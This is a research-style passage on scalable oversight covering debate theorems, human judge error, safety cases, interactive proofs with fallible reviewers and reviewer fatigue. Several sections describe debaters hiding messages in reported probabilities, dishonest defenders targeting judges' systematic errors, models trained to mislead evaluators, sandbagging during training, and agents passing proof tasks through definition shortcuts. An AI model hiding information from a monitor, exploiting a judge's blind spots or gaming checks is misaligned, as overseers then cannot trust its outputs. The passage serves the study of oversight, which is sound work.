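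The theorem shows only that debate reaches the same result as running M in full with real human answers, but with less work. A safety argument based on debate therefore also has to show that this result would be safe.

### Small errors on every question

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a random oracle, which answers yes to question z with probability P[O(z) = 1]. They call M *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

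|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here M^O means M with its questions answered by O, and the sup_z term is the largest difference between the two oracles on any question. A small change in the oracle's probabilities therefore changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much.

K depends on how M combines the answers. Suppose M asks 100 questions, and an ideal human would answer yes to all of them. If M accepts only when every answer is yes, a human who wrongly says no 1% of the time lowers the chance of acceptance from 100% to 37%, and K has to be about 100. If M accepts when most of the answers are yes, K = 2 is enough, and a 1% error rate almost never changes the result.

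The proof uses the condition to stop small errors from adding up. At each step the defender states a probability instead of an answer, and over T steps even errors of size 1/T could change the outcome. If the challenger disputes a probability, the verifier collects many human answers to that one question and compares the share of yes answers with the defender's probability. The number of answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol still require about 20 million answers to the disputed question.

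In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with obvious flaws. The defender excludes one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would call it flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if close to three quarters of them call it flawed. The debate settles how raters judge the study, and their judgment may be wrong.

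The Lipschitz condition gives some protection against human error. Let O be an ideal human and O′ the real one, and suppose their probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points on every question. If K = 2 and M would be right 90% of the time with ideal answers, it is right more than 80% of the time with real ones, which is still above the 2/3 that the debate theorem requires. But the bound depends on the question where O and O′ differ most. If the real human always gets even one question wrong that an ideal human always gets right, the difference is 1, and the bound gives no guarantee for any K of 1 or more.

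Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They list as open problems whether debate can work when the oracle errs on an arbitrary set of questions of limited size, or on a randomly chosen set.

### Random and systematic error

As with the mentors that learning agents consult, a majority vote helps only against independent mistakes. Suppose people answer 20% of questions wrongly. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 answers is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If people all get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the majority is still wrong on that fifth, even with 15,000 answers to each question.

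Distinguishing random errors from systematic ones requires asking each question more than once. At a 20% error rate, two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time if the errors are random and always if they are systematic. Strong agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Most real cases are probably mixtures. If people always get 10% of questions wrong and have an 11% chance of error on each of the others, the overall error rate is again about 20%, and repetition can't bring it below 10%.

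The theorem for random oracles assumes that the oracle's responses are independent even when the verifier repeats a question, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A person who remembers their last answer doesn't satisfy this assumption. Asking 15 different people avoids the memory problem, but they may all share a misconception.

Holland and colleagues also show that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters have some freedom in what they communicate. A model arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose true evidence that also reveals hints of neglected maintenance, a subject outside the question. In the formal version, the defender shifts each probability it reports by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the hidden message. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, the shift barely affects the defender's chance of winning.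 The amount of information leaked grows with Δ²T, where T is the number of steps. With K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so, ignoring constants, most of the message takes around six million steps to get through.

One proposal lets the challenger object to the defender's average deviation over the last W steps, which detects shifts about √W times smaller than a single-step check can. Because this check compares the defender's reports with the oracle's answers, it can catch a defender that drifts away from the human, but not a bias in the human's own answers.

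### Arguments that don't depend on one step

The simple protocol requires the defender to write out the whole computation. In recursive debate, the defender instead splits a claim into a few subclaims and the challenger picks one to be split further, until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest defender can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*. For example, the defender might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both models that the claim is false, but nobody can find the number's factors. The defender divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. One of these assertions is false, but neither model can tell which, so the challenger can only guess and will usually lose.

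In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the challenger gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. The defender then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither model can find the flaw, the challenger can give every subclaim a small chance of being false, and the defender can't reliably gain by disputing any of these estimates.

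For honest defenders to win, their arguments must be ρ-stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, even if the changes are correlated. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100. Without stability an honest defender may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average. (The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.)

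The theorem treats the human oracle as a fixed function with no errors, and the proof relies on this assumption most heavily in the last round. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest defender who loses points early can win them back when a person judges the final claim. An honest defender's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the recursion. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this minimum is 1/256, while a wrong human verdict can change the reward by up to 1. Wrong verdicts against an honest defender in one out of 256 debates can therefore cancel the entire guaranteed reward.

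Stability also limits how far random human errors can spread. If a person is wrong with probability at most e on each of the simplest claims, applying the definition at every level shows that the final answer is wrong with probability at most ρ^d · e. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an error rate of 0.1% on the simplest claims gives an error rate of at most 6.4% for the final answer. As with the Lipschitz bound, this is useful only if every one of the simplest claims has a small chance of error, because e = 1 if the person always gets even one of them wrong.

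*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender states an answer to every subclaim. The challenger either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to individual answers, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the defender claims that most of a set of studies support a result. If it says that two thirds of them do and the claim is false, a random pick from that two thirds finds a study that doesn't support the result at least a quarter of the time. If it relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the claim, so the challenger can reject the argument without reading any of the studies.

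A lie at the top leads to a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and the human then catches it. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each model whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs at least about ρ^d human queries, so using fewer would require assumptions about how people judge.

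Human error has a large effect on this protocol because the protocol needs many runs. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the verifier has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie in each run, so it needs 293 runs to catch the lie with 99% certainty. An honest defender must then win all 293, and has only a 5% chance of doing so if the human wrongly contradicts it in 1% of runs.

If the human's errors are random, the verifier can still tell an honest defender from a dishonest one by counting losses over many runs. With a 1% chance of error in either direction, an honest defender loses 1% of runs and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5%, so the verifier needs about 1,500 runs to tell them apart with 99% reliability. But if the dishonest defender puts its false claims where the human is always wrong, it loses no more often than an honest one, and extra runs don't help.

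### Spot checks on a single model

All of these protocols need a model that argues for the right answer. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and study proofs by a single untrusted model. Such proofs can't be efficient for every computation, because the output may depend on every human answer. They therefore assume that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers doesn't change the output. If the model claims a wrong output, more than a fraction ε of the human answers it lists must be false. The verifier can find one by checking a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε. Another part of the protocol checks that the questions and the remaining steps are right.

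In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make these proofs more efficient by saving a snapshot of the model and restoring it before each question, so that no answer can depend on earlier questions. They tested computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, and the verifier needed a median of about 76. The oracle was an image classifier, so the tests did not involve human error.

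Unlike the debate theorems, robustness protects against some systematic errors. Suppose a computation is ε-robust with ideal answers, and the real human is wrong on a fraction δ of the questions the computation asks, with δ < ε. The output is then still the ideal one, no matter which answers are wrong. But the errors reduce the robustness against a lying model to ε − δ. With ε = 5% and no human error, 59 spot checks find a false answer with 95% probability. With δ = 3%, the same probability takes 149 checks. If δ exceeds ε, the verifier may confirm a wrong output.

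Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes. They suggest achieving it by taking the majority answer of several people or by rephrasing questions, which may remove systematic errors that depend on the wording.

But many tasks can't be made robust in this way. One of the paper's main examples is a contract in which every passage must be right. With 1,000 clauses and 15 people judging each, changing 8 of the 15,000 answers is enough to reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the whole contract. This limits ε to about 0.05%, so the verifier would need over 5,000 spot checks, which is more work than having one person read all 1,000 clauses.

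Chen and colleagues have another protocol that needs only one query and doesn't require robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgment.

### Letting the challenger rewrite answers

Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), addressed systematic error directly in a 2025 post for the institute. The post assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The human is therefore a bounded adversary, whose errors can be in the worst possible places but are limited in total frequency. Irving wants an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, can be tested by experiments, and leads to usable protocols.

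The proposal adds a rule to debate that lets the challenger choose a set of questions on which it claims the human is unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, the challenger may replace the human's answer with any other. The set may have total probability at most ε under some distribution μ over questions.

If both models have unlimited computing power and play optimally, the defender wins if and only if it has an argument that survives every allowed set of changes. The challenger looks for the most damaging set, so if the defender wins and there are no more real human errors than assumed, those errors can't overturn its argument.

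For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε = 1%, so the challenger may rewrite 100 answers. A chain of 20 steps fails, because the challenger needs to rewrite only one answer. An argument from 500 pieces of evidence, 400 of them favourable, survives, because at least 300 remain favourable. The rule also blocks some true claims because they have no sufficiently redundant argument.

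The challenger can't list its set of questions because there are far too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of the challenger at the start and using it as a classifier. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the verifier uses a fresh copy of the snapshot to decide whether to reject the human's answer. Since each copy starts from the same state, its decisions can't depend on how the debate has gone. The verifier draws random questions from μ to check that the snapshot doesn't reject too many answers.

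However, the snapshot has to specify in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the debate, and this set could be very hard to work out. Building it up gradually might help, but the same question can come up in different branches, so the allowance can't simply be split between them. Irving is also unsure what happens when the models have limited computing power. The challenger could then allow only for errors that it can describe efficiently.

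### Which questions the error rate refers to

The assumption means little without a specified μ, which could be the natural distribution of questions people encounter or the distribution of questions trained debaters put to the judge. Irving points out that the two may be very different. Debaters could concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of the natural distribution, and the human could be wrong about most of them.

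A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let μ(x) be the natural frequency of question x and ν(x) its frequency in debates, and suppose debate makes no question more than R times as common, so that ν(x) ≤ Rμ(x). Adding up the questions the human gets wrong gives

error rate in debates = Σ ν(x) ≤ R · Σ μ(x) ≤ Rε.

At R = 50, a natural error rate of 1% can rise to 50% in debates if the questions that become more common are exactly those the human gets wrong. Training pushes in this direction whenever a debater wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To keep the error rate in debates below 1% at R = 50, the natural error rate must be below 0.02%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 15,000 sampled questions without a mistake, and an upper limit on R.

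Measuring errors under the debate distribution avoids the factor R. Developers can observe that distribution only after training, by running the models. It changes whenever they train the models further, so they would have to keep measuring the human's error rate.

### How to choose ε

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. One was that experiments can't determine ε without another source of truth to compare the human's answers with, and many of the questions people would want to ask have no such source. Irving replied that more resources sometimes give more accurate answers, for example when a team of experts spends longer on a question. If developers know μ, comparing ordinary judgments with these better ones gives some information about ε. Otherwise they could raise ε until the system starts to fail at useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving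 conceded that this isn't a great solution, but expects developers will have to set many safety parameters this way.

Neither method gives an upper bound on the human's errors. The comparison with experts misses any mistake that the experts also make. Raising ε as far as possible while keeping the system useful gives the most protection available, but the human's true error rate could still be higher than ε.

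Dai's other objection, an analogy, replaces the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program eventually stops. The debate is about one particular program, and the questions relevant to it are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. The challenger can therefore rewrite every relevant answer without exceeding its allowance, so the defender can win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle.

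Dai asked whether the challenger chooses its set after seeing the question under debate. It does in the snapshot version, so the objection applies. In the example with 10,000 questions, even the argument from 500 pieces of evidence holds only because it uses 5% of all the questions. A real debate uses far less than 1% of all the questions people might be asked, so under a broad μ the challenger could rewrite every human answer in the debate.

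One way around this is to measure ε over the questions that could come up in this debate. The challenger could then rewrite only a small share of the relevant answers, so a redundant argument could survive. This is close to the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues. It is also a much stronger assumption about people, because it excludes any topic on which the human is mostly wrong.

### Human input in a safety case

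A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI's sketch of one based on debate concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the datacentre is reset. Developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
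2. With those strategies, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate at that level.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The sketch lists "good human input" among its key assumptions. Human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge during debates. Good results on ordinary questions would not establish this. The sketch also restricts the agent to research questions on which UK AISI expects less systematic bias, and excludes those that involve value judgments. UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong safety argument of this kind yet, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't holding back during training.

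Systematic error also threatens the fourth claim, which depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent makes 200 decisions per session, an unacceptable outcome requires at least 10 bad ones, and 1% of all decisions are bad. If the bad decisions are independent, about one session in 25,000 reaches 10. If they instead all occur in the 5% of sessions that touch on a topic the judges misunderstand, a fifth of the decisions in those sessions are bad. The overall error rate is still 1%, but about one session in 20 ends in an unacceptable outcome.

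It is also unclear how reliable the human answers have to be. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study models that must learn from debate verdicts what the judge will accept. Even when the two models cooperate, they see only the verdicts, not the true answers. Suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, and they give a method that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k wrong ones, the number of mistakes is about k plus terms that grow more slowly.

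In one example, a learner with a reliable judge makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long it continues. If the judge instead gives an average of k wrong verdicts spread over 3k rounds, the verdicts carry no information, so the learner can only guess and is wrong in half of those rounds.

The agent in the sketch would do AI research, and one use for such agents is to study whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. Someone then has to combine many results into one overall judgment. Errors in those results are likely to be correlated, because the agents share training data and weights, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If an assumption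 they share has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong when it is false, that chance is at least 10%.

Debate can examine the steps in each paper, but people still have to judge how correlated the papers' errors are, and they may be systematically wrong about that too. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such a mistake, but here it may only be exposed by deploying a system that turns out to be dangerous.

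## Step-by-step checking by a person who makes mistakes

The debate theorems have no measure of a judge's mistakes, because they define the right answer by the judge's own answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), the person can be wrong, because the claim under review is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. The person carries out checks on the claim, and the theorem includes a number for how reliably they do so.

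### Checking a schedule one requirement at a time

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting or rejecting its claim. The procedure is *sound* if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, however the prover behaves. It is *complete* if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person.

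In the running example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists everything this claim requires. Each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model to point to the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check on those two sessions fails whatever the model replies.

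If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of finding it. A correctly executed check therefore passes a false claim with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. This false-pass bound follows from the structure of the task and doesn't depend on trusting the model.

### From single checks to a verdict

Let c be the execution reliability, a lower bound on the probability that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim fails a check whenever the check would expose the error and the person executes it correctly, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The check as executed therefore passes a false claim with probability at most

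q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This formula assumes the worst about mistakes, namely that every badly executed check passes.

The organiser keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and the organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or if time runs out before the value reaches the threshold.

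The soundness proof is easiest to follow as a bet. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this interpretation to Jean Ville's work in 1939. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is M.

1. The next check passes with probability at most q̄. If it passes, the value becomes M/q̄, and if it fails, the value becomes 0.
2. The expected new value is therefore at most q̄ × M/q̄ = M, so the value never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.
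3. Since the value starts at 1 and can't go below 0, its average is at most 1 whenever the review stops. As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, this holds even if the person decides when to stop by looking at the results so far.
4. If the value reaches 20 with probability p, its average at that moment is at least 20p. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%.

The proof assumes only that q and c hold at every step, so the checks need not be independent. The organiser can therefore follow up on suspicious answers, as long as a fixed share λ of the checks are still drawn at random. The false-pass bound then weakens to 1 − λ/J.

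### What a true claim has to survive

Every extra check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If an honest model always answers adequately and acceptance takes n passes, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is cⁿ. (If the model answers adequately only with probability a, the guarantee is (ac)ⁿ.) With δ = 0.05, this gives:

| q | c | Passes needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
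|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 32 | 4.9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |

The review in the first row meets its soundness target but is useless. If every mistake produces the wrong verdict, a false claim is more likely to be accepted than a true one. The organiser also learns little from a rejection. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) points out that a rejection is easier to interpret if an honest prover never fails by chance, but this review may reject 97% of true claims.

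When checks are weak, their reliability depends on how the person's error rate compares with the chance that a check exposes an error. Accepting 95% of true claims at δ = 0.05 requires an error rate of about a sixtieth of that chance. With q = 0.9, the person can make a mistake only about once in 600 checks.

Using one number for both kinds of mistake understates the guarantee. Soundness depends on the miss rate m, since the false-pass probability is at most 1 − (1 − m)(1 − q). Completeness depends on the false-alarm rate f, since the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (1 − f)ⁿ. If the organiser in the first row overlooks 10% of conflicts but sees a nonexistent one only 1% of the time, acceptance still takes 32 passes, but the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim rises from 3% to 72%. Unequal rates are probably closer to how people read schedules, since overlooking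 an overlap is easier than imagining one.

Another remedy is to repeat any check that fails and reject the claim only if it fails again. A true claim then fails a round only if the person makes two mistakes in a row, which happens with probability at most (1 − c)². If the draw hits a conflict, the claim is still rejected when the person gets both attempts right, so the false-pass bound becomes 1 − c²(1 − q). In the first row, acceptance now takes 36 rounds, and the guarantee for true claims rises to 70%. In the second row, the guarantee rises from 53% to 94%, and acceptance still takes six rounds.

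This works only if the person is at least 90% reliable on the second attempt, just after getting the same comparison wrong. Repetition doesn't remove a systematic error, so it would be better for someone else to make the second attempt.

Restarting the whole review is a worse solution. In the second row, where a single review rejects nearly half of true claims, allowing five attempts raises the chance of accepting a true claim to 98%, but it can also raise the chance of accepting a false one from 2.8% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review with its own 5% risk.

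### Many small checks or one large one

A ten-session schedule has 100 requirements: one availability check per session, and a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. With c = 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that acceptance takes 332 passes. If the organiser spends 80% of the checks on follow-up questions, acceptance takes 1,663. A true claim has almost no chance of being accepted in either review.

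Checking every entry on the list once is better than sampling entries at random. If the organiser is 99.9% reliable, a full pass accepts a true claim at least 90% of the time and a false one at most 0.1% of the time. With the same organiser, random sampling takes 299 draws and guarantees only that a true claim is accepted at least 74% of the time and a false one at most 5% of the time. If a false claim might break just one requirement, sampling at δ = 0.05 takes about three times as many checks as the list has entries.

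Sampling saves work when a false claim has to break many requirements at once. If it must break at least a tenth of them, q is 0.9 however long the list is, and 32 checks are enough even for 10,000 requirements. Chen and colleagues rely on the same property when they assume that changing a few human answers can't change a computation's output.

Small checks can also work better than a large one when the large one is hard to execute. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The reviewer can multiply A and B in full, which is exact, so q = 0. Or they can use a test Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, which compares A(Bt) with Ct for a random vector t of zeros and ones. If C is wrong, the two results differ for at least half of these vectors, so q = 0.5.

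In the example with 20 × 20 matrices, the reviewer gets the full multiplication right with probability 0.938. The review may therefore accept a false claim 6.2% of the time, above the 5% target. Five random tests with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of true claims, just above the 90% target. But each small test has to be about 98.9% reliable, while the full multiplication would need only 95%. Splitting the work therefore helps only if it makes each piece much easier.

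The reliabilities in this comparison are assumptions from an illustrative formula in which c rises with effort and expertise and falls with the amount a person has to keep in mind. If the full multiplication imposes half the assumed mental load, it also meets both targets, at 3.4% and 96.6%.

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting up less orderly material helps. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments that the research organisation Ought reported in 2020, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that in automated fact-checking, splitting a claim helped when the verdicts on its parts were reliable and could hurt when they were noisy.

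### Simulations without a person

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question, and the verifier challenged the answer and then accepted or rejected it. The results below show how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it. They include runs from *Trust but Verify* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains harder ones from many fields.

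| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
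| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

In another test on GPQA Diamond, the prover had the right answer but was instructed to defend a wrong one. The verifier, Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of runs, and in 9.1% when the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could easily be due to chance.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku 4.5 accepted false answers at least as often as true ones. *Trust but Verify* interprets this as a sign that the verifier knew too little for a review of any length to work. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously say that neither q nor c can be determined from the result. The verifiers carried out no prescribed checks and kept no evidence value, so these runs don't test the theorem and can't show how reliable people are. Zhang and colleagues propose experiments with human reviewers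 to measure their reliability.

### Reliability after every possible history

The theorem's most demanding assumption is about c. The bound has to hold at every step, whatever requirement the organiser has drawn, whatever answer the model has given, and whatever has happened before, including mistakes nobody noticed. It also has to hold when the model chooses its answers to make the check as difficult as possible. The model could do this with accurate answers alone, for example by burying Lee's two session times in a page of other correct records.

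An average success rate doesn't establish such a bound. Suppose nine out of ten organisers never make a mistake and the tenth passes everything, so their average reliability is 90%. With q = 0.5 and six checks, the formula gives at most a 2.8% chance that a false claim gets through. If one organiser, picked at random, does all six checks, the real figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁶, or about 11%, and extra checks can't bring it below 10%. The formula fails because earlier results are evidence about which organiser is checking. After a false claim has passed six checks, the chance that it's the tenth organiser has risen from 10% to 88%.

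One organiser with a blind spot causes the same problem. If they always misread sessions listed in another time zone, c is 0 for the requirements involving those sessions, and a schedule whose only conflict involves one of them will pass every check.

Wording also appears to affect how well people check. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotional language to fallacious arguments while trying to keep the logic the same. People's accuracy at telling whether an argument was fallacious fell by 5.5% in relative terms, and their score for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a larger effect from training a model on human approval. Evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one of two question-answering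 setups.

Neither experiment measured c for a prescribed check, but a similar drop in c would let more false claims through. If the organiser assumes c = 0.9 but the model's answers reduce it to 0.6, six passes with q = 0.5 let through up to 12% of false claims instead of 2.8%.

Designers can protect c by giving the model less influence over the check. They can fix the requirements and records in advance, limit the model's answer to a pointer, and have software display the two session times side by side. But these restrictions also reduce what the conversation contributes. A reviewer can run Freivalds' test on a submitted matrix without asking the model anything, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether dialogue works any better than showing the reviewer the same evidence all at once.

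### Which tasks supply such checks

Election audits are a working example of random sampling from a complete list. *RiLACS* (2021) describes audits in which officials draw paper ballots at random until a sequential test confirms the announced result, or count every ballot if it never does. A small sample can be enough because whether the result is wrong depends on the overall share of votes, not on one hidden ballot. The checker is ideal here too, since *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) assumes that the full manual count finds the correct outcome.

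Exact recomputation is another way to check work. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), an AI agent writes a few lines of code for every number in a research paper, and software reruns the code on the raw data. This reliably shows whether the code produces the printed number, but not whether it calculates what the sentence describes. For example, the code may count 14 data series when the sentence refers to the 12 distinct ones.

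Proof assistants such as Lean, which check formal proofs line by line, bring q close to zero even for proofs that no person could follow. The person then only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that this is much less work than checking the proof. However, it also reports that 34 of 71 Lean tasks in one swarm of AI agents passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

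Experts make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a formal statement was faithful in 75.9% to 91.1% of cases. If each case has a right answer, two reviewers who disagree on 24% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 12%. One exact check with c = 0.88 would let through up to 12% of unfaithful statements.

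Proof-checking software can be wrong too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe two bugs, fixed six days apart in July 2026, that let a malicious program make Lean's core accept a proof of any statement. The recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs protected users from the first bug but not the second.

Many other tasks have no known false-pass bound. A reviewer who checks randomly drawn lines of a program could miss a back door created by two functions that are each harmless alone, so the list of lines isn't a complete list of requirements. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input, along with preferences, creative work and contested judgments.

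Questioning a model freely doesn't supply a bound either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about scientific discoveries before and after an exchange with a single expert who argued for one answer. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. In such a conversation, a persuasive answer can make the judge more confident even though the claim hasn't passed any check that a false claim would be likely to fail.

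## Workload, fatigue and measured reliability

The theorem about step-by-step checking requires a person to stay reliable after every possible history, including one with three hundred earlier checks. A system that keeps asking for approval can tire out the person it depends on. Researchers have begun to model this fatigue, and several experiments from 2026 measured how often overseers catch the problems they should.

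### Requests that use up attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who approves or rejects the actions of an AI agent. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r is the probability that they stop a dangerous action, and it depends on the number of requests ℓ they have already handled:

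r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope · max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity C of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, and by the 65th the reviewer catches one in five.

A guard needs to escalate enough actions to catch the dangerous ones without wearing out the reviewer. At capacity 25, the best guard escalates 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57% when the guard escalates everything. At capacity 50, the best guard escalates 72% of actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

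The best policy is different if the reviewer is assumed never to tire. Turan counts a catastrophic action that goes ahead without review as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request. With that weighting, it is best to escalate almost everything.

The formula can also be used to decide which requests are worth making. An extra request to a fresh reviewer moves every later request one place along the curve. Reliability drops by 0.02 at each of the 40 places on the slope, so if a share d of the actions there are dangerous, the reviewer catches 0.02 × 40 × d = 0.8d fewer of them. But the reviewer also catches the extra action if it is dangerous, which has probability p. The request therefore helps only if p > 0.8d, so the action must be nearly as likely to be dangerous as the ones it delays. This assumes that enough requests follow to fill the slope. If the guard could collect all the requests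 and present the riskiest first, extra ones would go to the end of the queue and could only help.

Turan's numbers come from 125 difficult actions that Turan chose and labelled by hand. Two thirds of them count as dangerous, a far higher share than most agents would produce. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. To estimate how much reviewers agree about risk, Turan had three language-model personas label the actions. They agreed only moderately, with one labelling 87 actions safe and another 45. Turan points out that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true losses would be higher. The curve also has no term for recovery, so breaks do not reduce fatigue in the model.

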